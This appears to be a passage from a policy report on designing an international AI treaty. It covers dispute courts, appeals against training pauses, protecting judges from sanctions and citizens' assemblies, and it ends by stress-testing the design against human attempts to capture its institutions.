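The International Court of Justice could hear disputes between an AI treaty's parties, so they would not need to set up a new court. But only states can sue or be sued there, so a laboratory could not challenge an order, and judgments usually take years. Arbitration, in which the two sides choose the people who decide their case, is quicker to arrange and easier to keep private. However, each panel disbands after its case, and the next one may interpret the same clause differently.

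A new tribunal can allow companies to be parties to its cases. Under the law of the sea treaty, a chamber of eleven judges can hear disputes between the Seabed Authority and the mining companies it regulates. In its first 25 years, the chamber gave one advisory opinion and decided no disputes. An AI treaty could avoid paying for idle judges by keeping seven on retainer and calling on three when a case arrived.

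The treaty must also specify whether a party can refuse to appear before the court. Jurisdiction is compulsory if joining the treaty means accepting the court, and optional if each state can decide separately. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Britain generally accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. If jurisdiction were optional, an AI court would therefore probably have no jurisdiction over the states with the leading laboratories.

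Those states may accept compulsory jurisdiction over complaints against treaty bodies more readily than over complaints against themselves, because a court could then protect them from an unfair inspection or pause. The treaty could make accepting both a condition of holding a council seat, though a state that hosts most of the laboratories might be able to negotiate an exemption.

Rules about who can sue, known as standing, can bias a court even if its judges are fair. If only laboratories and their governments could sue, the court could find that a treaty body had been too strict but never that it had been too lenient. Officials who wanted to avoid losing cases would have a reason to approve doubtful training runs. Any party to the treaty should therefore be able to challenge a permit or a decision to drop an inspection.

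A laboratory also needs its own right to sue, because its government may be unwilling to help. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have relied on the US government to argue its case in 2026. But a laboratory should be able to challenge only orders addressed to it, because otherwise rivals could use lawsuits to delay each other. Ordinary citizens need a cheaper way to complain than going to court.

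### How closely judges should examine technical findings

It would be better for judges to ask whether the evidence could reasonably support the decision than to check only procedure or decide the technical question again. If they checked only whether officials had followed the right procedure, a director-general who followed it could stop a laboratory on worthless evidence. Deciding the technical question again would let three lawyers overrule the scientific panel.

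The ICJ did something similar when Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic. Japan said it was killing the whales for research, and scientists for both sides answered questions in court. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without deciding whether the research was good science. In 2014 they ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. Japan had planned to kill 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but over the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It still said the research could meet its aims, which made the original numbers hard to justify.

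Judges in an AI case could ask whether the treaty's staff had tested the model that the order stopped, whether they had repeated the test, and how they had explained conflicting results. The judges would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they would still need help to understand the staff's answers. The law of the sea treaty lets a court choose at least two scientific experts to sit with the judges without voting. An AI court could do the same and give both sides the experts' answers in writing, so that the laboratory or the director-general could correct any mistakes.

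### A laboratory appeals against a pause

On 1 March the director-general pauses a training run on 10,000 chips in Country A. Treaty staff have found that an early version of the model helped with three of five steps in making a dangerous virus. Country B's intelligence service also reports that the laboratory has switched off a safeguard. Under the emergency procedure proposed earlier, the pause can last 30 days, and the council can extend it by up to 90 more. An appeal could follow this timetable.

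| Days after the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The director-general gives the laboratory a summary of the reasons and sends the court the full file |
| 2 | The laboratory appeals |
| 3 | A lawyer with security clearance reads the secret evidence for the laboratory |
| 5 | Three judges and two technical advisers hold a closed hearing |
| 7 | The judges keep, narrow or lift the pause |
| 60 | The judges give a full judgment |

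A week is short, but courts can work quickly when their rules require it. The law of the sea tribunal must hold a hearing on the release of a detained ship within 15 days and give judgment within 14 days of the hearing. An AI court would need judges on call and a file that was complete when the director-general issued the order.

The pause should stay in force during that week. Leaving the chips idle would cost about $5 million at $3 an hour per chip, but if the laboratory finished the model and someone stole or published the weights, nobody could recall them. The EU's judges made a similar choice when they left Kadi's money frozen. If the judges miss their deadline, the pause should still end after 30 days unless the council extends it, so that court delays cannot prolong it.

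The secret evidence is harder to handle because the test results could help someone make the virus and Country B does not want to expose its source. British courts deal with such evidence through special advocates, lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the person it concerns. They generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards, so they may miss an innocent explanation the person could have given.

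The laboratory therefore needs a summary specific enough to answer, not just a statement that its model is dangerous. For example, if it learns that staff tested version 14 on 20 February, it can reply that it added safeguards in version 15. If Country B will not show its report to the judges, they should ignore the report. They might miss a genuine warning, but otherwise any government could stop a rival's laboratory by making an accusation and withholding the evidence.

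Here the judges might find that the tests on version 14 were sound but did not show what the current version could do. They could keep the training run paused for ten days while staff repeated the tests on the current version, and let the laboratory use the chips to run approved models for customers in the meantime. This would reduce the laboratory's loss without letting it finish the model.

If the order turns out to be wrong, the laboratory will want compensation. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for thirty days would cost $216 million, more than the treaty body's annual budget in the earlier example. A director-general might never stop a large run if one mistake could bankrupt the organisation.

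Compensation should therefore be due only if the order lacked the evidence the treaty required or an official acted in bad faith. It could cover the cost of the idle chips but not lost profits, and come from a separate fund so that it did not take money from inspections. Some laboratories would then lose money through no fault of their own, because the director-general had acted on a reasonable warning that proved false. That seems acceptable if it keeps the body willing to act.

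### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

A court with good procedures still needs judges to hear cases. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Three of them heard each appeal. Reverse voting kept any one state from blocking their rulings, but appointing a judge required consensus, so a single state could block an appointment.

American governments of both parties complained that the WTO's Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own rulings as precedents and created obligations that members had never accepted. They particularly objected to its rulings against American duties on goods that foreign companies sold at unfairly low prices. Some other members shared parts of this criticism. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because of his rulings. From 2017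 the Trump administration refused to let the WTO fill any vacancy on the body.

By October 2018 only three judges were left, the minimum needed to hear an appeal. Two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019, and the body could not hear new appeals after that. The Biden administration kept blocking appointments. By late 2025 a group of 130 members had proposed about 90 times that the seats be filled, and the United States had refused each time.

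The loss of the Appellate Body also weakened the panels that hear disputes first. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Before 1995 a losing state could veto a ruling against it, and blocking the appointments has in effect given that veto back to any state that appeals.

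In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO rules already let two states settle a dispute by arbitration. Members of the arrangement promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with each other, and three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. The arbitrators decided the first appeal, over Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe, within 90 days. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

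The arrangement shows that willing states can replace a court quickly, but it does not bind the United States or India, which have not joined. Its members also choose the pool by consensus, so any one of them could obstruct it in the same way. If an AI treaty lost its court, a similar substitute might work well for most parties but leave out the state with the most important laboratories.

### Sanctions on judges

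A state can also put pressure on a court it has not joined. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other serious international crimes, and has 125 member states. The US government objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis because neither the United States nor Israel is a member. But the court's treaty gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

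In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC). By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and one other lawyer, according to a court statement reposted on a news site (C0RI0LANUS, 2026, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations*). One of the sanctioned judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, was previously the Security Council's first ombudsperson.

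Prost and two other judges sued over the sanctions in New York in June 2026. Their complaint, *Prost v. Trump* (2026), states that they can no longer use credit cards, banks, or services such as Google and Amazon, and that some judges cannot get health insurance. Anyone who violates the sanctions by providing them with services can face up to 20 years in prison. The judges argue that the sanctions are meant to punish their past rulings and influence later ones.

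On 9 October the United States extended its sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, American banks and American technology companies, which have six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us". The court replied in *The ICC strongly rejects US sanctions against the institution* that its fate now also depended on the states that had created it.

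The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", according to Quell. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asked the EU to use it immediately, warning that banks, insurers and technology companies risked penalties for serving the court. On 3 November, Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) was still urging the European Commission to act before the transition period ended. The statute might not be enough, because a European bank that kept serving the court could lose its access to dollars.

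American judges have provided some protection from sanctions. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC* describes an order that protects two US-based groups but not the ICC.

An AI court would be even more exposed, because it would need chips and software to examine technical evidence, and American companies supply much of both. The court could hold a year's budget in several currencies and run its own computers on software that no single government could switch off. The parties could also pass blocking laws before the court opened, rather than having to agree on them in a crisis.

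### Slow, unelected and easy to ignore

The usual objections to judges are that they are slow, unelected and poorly informed about technology. Kadi's case supports the first objection, since almost seven years passed between his listing and the 2008 judgment. Deadlines can reduce delays and technical advisers can help judges understand the technology, but the judges would still be unelected.

Judges can change what a treaty requires of states by the way they interpret it, and the United States complained that the WTO's Appellate Body did this. Governments can correct a bad interpretation by amending the treaty, but amendments to its most important articles should be hard to pass, so the interpretation could last for years. The treaty could instead let its assembly reject an interpretation by a double majority, for future cases only. WTO members can adopt their own interpretations by a three-quarters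 majority but have never done so, perhaps because the threshold is too high.

A harder problem is that a powerful state can ignore a ruling. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines near Nicaraguan ports. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, but China had refused to take part and does not recognise the result. States can ignore even a quick ruling. In March 1999 the ICJ took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, but Arizona executed him on the day of the order.

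A court has no police, but it can authorise other states to respond. The WTO can let a state that wins a case raise tariffs on the loser's goods, which helps large economies most. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States for up to $21 million a year over restrictions on online gambling. Antigua has never retaliated, and the United States has kept the restrictions.

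A ruling under an AI treaty should allow all parties to respond together, for example by refusing to sell chips or chip-making equipment to a state that defies the court. This could work well against a country that imports its chips, but much less well against the United States. Even if the United States defied the court, a ruling would give other governments an independent view of the evidence and help an American laboratory that wanted to refuse an unlawful order. Some states comply with rulings, at least for a time. Japan stopped its Antarctic whaling programme after the International Court of Justice ruled against it in 2014, but it began a smaller one the following year and left the International Whaling Commission in 2019.

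### Clauses that keep a court alive

The WTO's experience suggests filling seats by majority vote, with a fallback if the vote fails:

> The assembly shall elect seven judges by a majority of those voting, each for a single nine-year term. No two judges may share a nationality. If a seat stays empty for 90 days, the secretariat shall fill it by lot from the qualified candidates.

A single term frees judges from the pressure of seeking reappointment, as it would the director-general. The ICC also uses nine-year terms and elects a third of its judges every three years, so one election cannot replace the whole court. An AI treaty could stagger its elections the same way. Over time, a stable majority of parties could still elect only judges who favor it, so an independent committee should check candidates' qualifications and ties to AI laboratories before the vote.

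The next clause covers the gap between judges:

> A judge whose term has ended shall serve until a successor takes office, for up to two years, and shall finish any case already begun.

ICJ judges also stay until their replacements arrive. If the WTO had used this rule without a time limit, judges whose terms ended from 2017 onwards would have stayed on, and the Appellate Body could have kept hearing appeals after December 2019. The time limit is there to stop a state that likes the existing judges from keeping them in office by blocking their successors.

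A third clause removes the benefit of disabling an appeal court:

> If the appeal judges cannot begin hearing a case within 30 days, the first ruling becomes final.

Some wrong rulings would then stand, but a losing state could no longer escape a judgment by ensuring that nobody could hear its appeal. The first court's seats would need the same protection, or a state could block appointments there instead.

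The last clause deals with pressure on the judges themselves:

> A party that penalises a judge or court employee for official work breaches this treaty. Every other party shall forbid companies on its territory from applying the penalty.

A state outside the treaty could still impose sanctions on the court, as the United States has done to the ICC. But companies in every member country would have a legal duty to keep serving the court, and its staff would not have to wait for each government to decide whether to help them.

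## Giving citizens a formal role

A treaty court can help only people who have standing to sue, and most people an AI treaty affects would not have it. Citizens can still check the treaty's authorities in four other ways, which give them very different amounts of power.

| Role | Whom it checks | What obliges anyone to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the treaty through parliaments or referendums | The governments that negotiate it | The state cannot join without approval, if its law requires one |
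| Deliberating in assemblies chosen by lot | Whoever asked for the advice | Nothing, unless a law or the treaty requires a reply |
| Filing complaints | States and treaty bodies that break the rules | A deadline for answering and a published finding |
| Watching through published records | Delegates, officials and laboratories | A right to request records and appeal against refusals |

### Parliaments and referendums

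Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret, and the EU and 22 of its member states signed it. In July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, which kept the EU out.

Voters can also win changes to a treaty by rejecting it in a referendum. In June 1992, Danish voters rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty by about 46,000 votes. The treaty could not take effect unless every member state ratified it, so the other governments offered Denmark four exemptions, and Danish voters approved it the next year. Voters in a country with a leading AI laboratory could win an exemption from a training limit in the same way, so an AI treaty should forbid exemptions and be able to take effect without ratification by every signatory.

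Both kinds of approval happen once and cover the whole treaty. A parliament that accepted a limit of 10^24 calculations has no say when officials later change it. Requiring every parliament to approve each new limit would be too slow, but the treaty could require their approval for amendments to the articles that divide authority.

### How a citizens' assembly chooses its members

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people who study an issue, question experts and make recommendations. Organisers first invite people at random, and typically only 8% to 13% accept, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). The volunteers usually differ from the wider population, so a second lottery selects members from among them to fit quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The selection algorithm assigns a probability to each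 panel that meets the quotas, and the lottery then picks one using those probabilities (*The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026).

Suppose 1,500 people volunteer for 150 seats in an assembly, and half the seats must go to people who left school early. If only 300 of the volunteers left school early, each of them has a 25% chance of a seat, compared with about 6% for each of the other 1,200. The quotas make the assembly look more like the population by giving volunteers unequal chances. They don't correct for differences that have no quota, such as how much people trust their government.

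### The 2021 Global Assembly

Civil society groups organised a global citizens' assembly before the 2021 UN climate conference, COP26. They raised nearly $1 million from foundations and the Scottish Government, according to Participedia. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how an algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India. Local organisations recruited 675 candidates near these points, and a second lottery chose one person for each point.

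The group selected closely matched the world's population on age, sex and education, but recruitment was less random than it looked. Some recruiters invited friends or acquaintances, and recruiters in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event.

The members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at COP26. Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. No negotiator had to consider it, and the organisers had assumed that institutions would ignore it. The assembly's question, how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way", was also too broad to produce proposals that negotiators could use. But 97% of the members who answered a survey called the experience very or quite valuable.

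The assembly also shows how organisers can steer citizens without telling them what to think. A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the briefing material. The committee concentrated on what governments could do within five years, and more on cutting emissions than on adapting to a hotter climate. The members' discussions neglected the same subjects as the committee. About a third of the members had said before the assembly that climate change was not a global crisis, but nobody argued this in the discussions the evaluators studied. Curato and colleagues suggest the briefing as a possible cause, though they could not prove it. Most experts testified by recorded video, so members had few chances to challenge them.

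In an assembly on AI, the laboratories, their critics and the members could each choose a third of the witnesses. Witnesses should answer questions live, and a majority of members should be able to change the question the assembly is considering. This would take longer and might confuse some members, but it would stop any one side from controlling the briefing.

A second Global Assembly met online from January to March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories spent 42 hours on food and climate. The organisers had worked with Brazil, which presided over the COP30 climate conference, to set up a "Citizens' Track". This gives citizens better access to negotiators, but doesn't oblige negotiators to answer them.

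### Citizen deliberations on AI

Companies, universities and governments have consulted the public about AI since 2025. In November 2025 Meta and Stanford University, with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, held a forum on AI agents for 503 people in India and the United States. They used deliberative polling, which Stanford CDDRL explains is a way to measure what people think after they have studied and discussed a subject. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will build agents, so the answers cannot show whether people want them to.

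Universities that run citizen deliberations have less commercial interest in the results. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's AI law, and compared them with control groups. The next month, EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers obtained 7,000 random addresses from the federal statistics office. The assembly's 40 members made 20 proposals.

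California's state government instead opened its online consultation to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists company accountability for harm among the most popular demands. But because participants selected themselves, the results may not reflect what most Californians think. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, reported in *Democracy and AI* that its six dialogues in 2025 drew over 10,000 people from more than 70 countries.

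These exercises produced advice, which companies and governments could ignore. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes an older experiment that did change a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which made it less biased in some areas. But a company that consults the public voluntarily can also stop, and in January 2026 Anthropic published new principles for its Claude models that its own staff had written with a few outside experts.

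Governments can also reject citizens' advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland's government, by contrast, put an assembly's recommendation to end the constitutional ban on abortion to a referendum in 2018, and voters approved it. In East Belgium, a permanent citizens' council sets the agenda for assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' proposals and give reasons for rejecting any.

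In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks UN bodies to create "docking points" where they would hear evidence from citizens' assemblies. A treaty should go further and put an assembly's recommendations on the council's agenda automatically. The council would then have 90 days to accept each one or publish its reasons for refusing and how every member voted. It could still refuse, which is reasonable when an assembly of 150 people has made a mistake.

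### Who would fill 150 seats

The UN projects a world population of about 8.30 billion in 2026, including 1.477 billion people in India and 1.413 billion in China. In an assembly of 150, each seat would represent about 55 million people. After rounding, India would get 27 seats and China 26, or 53 together. The United States would get six. The Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making equipment, would have about a one-in-three chance of getting a seat.

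Regional quotas would change these numbers a great deal. The table uses the UN's six regions, which place Mexico in Latin America.

| | By population | Ten per region, the rest by population | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Africa | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| Europe | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12 | 17 | 25 |
| Northern America | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| Oceania | 1 | 11 | 25 |
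| India and China, within Asia's total | 53 | 37 | 15 |

Equal quotas would make a person in Oceania about a hundred times as likely to get a seat as a person in Asia, which is hard to defend in a body meant to represent people instead of states. But if decisions need two-thirds, or 100 votes, strict proportionality would let the members from India and China block them together, since blocking takes only 51 members. The middle option prevents this and gives small islands a voice.

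Members from the same country have no particular reason to vote together unless somebody makes them. That is a real danger in China, where the government could choose the candidates, coach them or punish them afterwards. The danger extends beyond China, since Freedom House, an American monitoring group, rates countries with about two-fifths of the world's people as "not free". Leaving these countries' seats empty would exclude the people who already have the least say and give their governments an excuse to reject the result.

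Members would be safer if the assembly kept their names confidential, let them vote secretly and published results only by region. If it published results by country and one of China's 26 members dissented, the government would know that somebody had, and might find out who. These precautions would not help a member whose government had arranged their selection, so independent recruiters would need access to the country. If a government refused them access, the assembly could fill the country's seats with citizens living abroad, though emigrants often think differently from people at home.

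### Work that suits an assembly

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should accept and at reviewing whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly can help set limits in advance on what they may do.

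Secrecy still causes trouble when an assembly reviews a decision afterwards. If the director-general paused a training run because the model could help someone make a virus, it would be unsafe to show the test results to all 150 members. Ten members drawn by lot could read the file under an oath of secrecy and tell the others whether the public summary was fair. The others would have to trust those ten members instead of the officials under review.

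Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, make a more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that laboratories and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that this requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. A citizens' assembly independent of laboratories and governments might be more credible than evaluators whom the laboratories hire. But the assembly cannot count chips itself, so it would depend on the accuracy of inspectors' reports.

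### Complaints from the public

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, whose parties are mainly in Europe and Central Asia, gives people the right to obtain environmental information and take part in environmental decisions. Anyone who thinks a party is breaking the convention can write to its Compliance Committee, without a lawyer and without having suffered harm. The committee's nine members serve as individuals, and environmental groups can nominate candidates. The accused party has up to five months to answer. The committee then hears both sides and publishes its findings, which the meeting of all parties can endorse.

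In December 2008 ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained that the EU made it almost impossible for the public to challenge its institutions' decisions in court. The committee found the EU in breach in March 2017. The EU opposed endorsing the finding that September, and because the parties were deciding by consensus, they postponed the matter for four years. The EU changed its law in October 2021, and the parties endorsed the finding that month, almost 13 years after the complaint. Under an AI treaty, reverse voting would prevent such a postponement, since a finding would stand unless two-thirds of the parties rejected it.

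The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, takes complaints from groups of two or more people who say a bank project has harmed or may harm them. Its three members check whether the bank followed its own rules. Management must respond within 21 working days, and the bank's executive directors decide whether the panel may investigate. If the panel finds a breach, management has six weeks to propose a remedy.

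In 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet complained on behalf of people in Qinghai, in western China, about a plan to move some 58,000 farmers onto land that Tibetans and Mongols used. The panel found that bank staff had broken several rules. In July 2000 China gave up the bank's $40 million and said it would pay for the project itself, so the complaint ended the bank's involvement but not necessarily the resettlement. The case also shows why outsiders should be able to complain for people who cannot safely do so themselves.

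The Aarhus rule on who may complain is the better model for AI, because a dangerous training run could affect anyone. But one person with an AI model could file thousands of complaints in a day. A registrar could require complainants to give their real names, keep those names confidential, and combine complaints about the same decision. Laboratory staff would still need their own protected channel, because they can reveal facts that the public cannot see.

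### Published records

The Aarhus Convention helps complainants get evidence by requiring authorities to answer requests for environmental information, normally within a month, and to give reasons for any refusal and allow an appeal. An AI treaty could adopt the same rules and also require states' votes, training permits and overdue inspections to be published without a request. It could allow delays in publishing details that would help spies or thieves, as long as each delay had an end date.

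Publicity has less effect when it doesn't cover the decision itself. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how four candidates for UN Secretary-General answered questions in live broadcasts from April 2026. But the Security Council, whose recommendation largely determines who is chosen, votes in private.

### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

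The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban that would last until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify which public, how strong the support must be or who would measure it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives citizens no vote on ending the ban.

Polls are the cheapest way to consult citizens, but the wording of a question can change the answers. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five American polls from 2026. In late September, Quinnipiac University found that 77% of adults wanted companies to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". A CBS News/YouGov poll a week earlier omitted that phrase and found 55%. Different samples may explain part of the gap. Neither poll included a question about whether people would accept superintelligence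 if scientists thought it safe, and polls of Americans don't show what people in other countries think.

Landemore proposes consulting the whole world through the AI companies' own chatbots, three of which reach around a billion people each. She accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, and wants slower human assemblies to correct it. This could be a useful way to collect ideas but a bad way to decide whether to lift the ban, because the companies would be running the consultation on whether to let them proceed.

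A referendum has more authority, since every adult can vote on the same question. However, India, China and the United States have no procedure for a national referendum, so their legislatures would have to decide instead. Voters may also have little time to study the question, and AI laboratories could spend heavily on the campaign.

Assembly members have that time, but there are few of them. Even a perfectly random sample of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a vote of 80 to 70 would be weak evidence of what a well-informed public would want, while a vote of 100 to 50 would be much stronger evidence.

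A treaty could therefore use an assembly and then a vote. Once the scientific panel had issued its certificate, the assembly would examine it and decide whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. Approval would require 100 of the assembly's 150 votes and a majority in at least four of the six regions. Two-thirds of the parties to the treaty would then have to approve by parliamentary vote or referendum, including a majority of the states that host frontier laboratories and a majority of those that don't. Opinion polls could inform both stages but would not be binding.

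These requirements could keep the ban in force even if most people wanted to end it, perhaps because they hoped superintelligence would cure diseases that were killing them. The argument for accepting this serious drawback is that the public can reconsider later if it keeps the ban, but may be unable to reverse a decision to end it.

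## Testing a complete design against takeover and deadlock

Drafters usually negotiate a treaty's powers one at a time, but someone who wants to take over the treaty can combine them. The table therefore shows the earlier choices as a single design, for a treaty with forty parties, five of which host frontier laboratories, and a nine-member council. The design is an illustration, and real negotiators would change much of it.

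| Power | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute threshold | Two-thirds of the assembly, with a majority of host states and a majority of the others | Court, if the vote broke the rules | The old threshold stays |
| Permitting a large training run | Licensing office, scientific panel and council, all three | Court | The run does not start |
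| Inspecting a suspected site | Any party, by request | Three-quarters of the council | The inspection goes ahead |
| Ordering an emergency pause | Director-general and the scientific panel's chair | Six council members, or the court | The pause ends after 30 days |
| Punishing a breach | Council, without the accused, once the court has found a breach | Court | Each party may still refuse to sell the offender chips |
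| Appointing the director-general | Assembly, for one six-year term | 21 parties, after an independent panel finds misconduct | A deputy from another country takes over |
| Setting the budget | Assembly, with a 10% cap on any payer | Nobody, but the inspector-general audits it | Last year's budget continues |
| Lifting the ban on superintelligence | Scientific panel, then a citizens' assembly, then two-thirds of the parties | Any of these, by refusing | The ban stays |
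| Amending the articles that divide authority | Two-thirds of the parties, each with its parliament's approval | Any 14 parties | The text stays |

The licensing office belongs to the secretariat. The inspector-general does not, and can investigate anyone who works for the treaty.

### Five attempts at takeover

Suppose the president of a host state wants a larger model than the treaty allows. The president first dismisses the heads of the national regulator, which an American president can probably do at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*, and then orders a laboratory to train the model in a military data centre. With 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, a run of 5 × 10^25 calculations would take about six days. The first visible sign would be the dismissals, followed by a gap in the chips' usage records. The treaty's inspectors could demand entry, and the president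 would need seven of the nine council members to stop them, but soldiers could still lock the gate. The other parties could then go to court and stop selling the country chip-making equipment, and laboratory staff could refuse the order, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. Only the staff could act within six days. Under this design, the other parties could easily detect the breach and punish it, but they could not reliably prevent it.

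A company would probably start by offering licensing officials well-paid jobs and giving members of the scientific panel access to its models. It would also leave its worst test results out of its application. Outsiders might first notice that the auditor could not repeat the company's tests, or that several officials had stepped aside because of job offers. The scientific panel can stop the training run by counting missing results as failures. If the company has won over the panel too, the council can still refuse the permit, and any party can challenge the permit in court. If those checks also fail, the main hope is that an employee warns the inspector-general before anyone steals or publishes the weights.

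An intelligence agency can try to steer inspections without any votes by offering cameras, analysts and tips about hidden data centres, much as American intelligence helped UNSCOM. If one government's tips led to 15 of the 20 inspections that parties requested in a year, nearly all of them in rival countries, the inspector-general could find that pattern in the inspection log, publish it and have engineers from rival states take the cameras apart. Even if the inspector-general missed it, tips could steer at most half of all inspections, because inspectors choose the sites for the other half by lot.

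Suppose a donor wants to give $40 million for inspections, but a cap limits any one payer to $20 million of the $200 million budget. The donor could get around the cap by sending $8 million through each of five foundations. Five new gifts with similar conditions would be a warning sign. The inspector-general can trace who controls the foundations, and the assembly can refuse the money, provided the treaty counts payers under common control as one. If both miss the connection and the donor later threatens to stop paying, a reserve fund would let the inspectors keep working for a time.

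The secretariat could take over gradually. The director-general might begin by changing how the treaty counts calculations and calling this a technical correction. A hundred such corrections a year, none of them on the assembly's agenda, would be the warning sign. The inspector-general can report them, and any party can challenge them in court. If nobody does, 21 parties can still remove the director-general once an independent panel has found misconduct, and the term ends after six years. But the next director-general could continue the same practices because the staff stay.

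The inspector-general is the main defence against a takeover through the agency, the donor or the secretariat. Anyone who captured the inspector-general's office first could try all three routes at much less risk. The design needs a backup, such as an outside investigator whom the court appoints when any five parties ask for one.

### Independence matters more than the number of checks

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three bodies that approve training runs has a 10% chance of capture by someone who wants a dangerous run to go ahead. If the captures are independent, the chance that all three are captured is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A weakness shared by all three could make that chance much higher.

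Now suppose one government funds all three bodies and has a 5% chance of capturing them together. The total risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, some 50 times higher. Adding a fourth body that the same government funds and could capture with the others would reduce the risk only to 5.0%. Halving the chance of joint capture, perhaps by finding a second source of money, would reduce it to 2.6%.

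Each added body also makes a wrongful refusal more likely. If each of the three independently has a 10% chance of refusing a sound proposal, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. With four bodies it is 34%. Adding bodies also helps a rival who wants to stop a sound run, since capturing any one body is enough.

The treaty could instead require approval from any two of the three. The probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three fail is 0.001, so the probability that at least two fail is 0.028. The same calculation applies to wrongful refusal.

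| | All three must approve | Two of three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Improper approval, with independent capture | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Improper approval, with a shared patron as well | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Wrongful refusal | 27% | 2.8% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would change with the stakes, because a permit worth billions of dollars attracts more effort than a small one. The calculation also treats wrongful refusals as independent, though three bodies that rely on the same faulty test may all refuse.

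On these figures, the sample design is too strict for routine cases. Two approvals could be enough for a training run similar to ones that have already proved safe. A run larger than any before it should need all three, because a mistake might be impossible to undo.

### More vetoes, less change

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players can shrink the set of changes that all of them accept, but cannot enlarge it. One of Tsebelis's examples is the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987. Until then, any government in the Council of Ministers could in practice block a law. Once the Council used majority votes, it passed hundreds of measures, and the single market was complete within five years.

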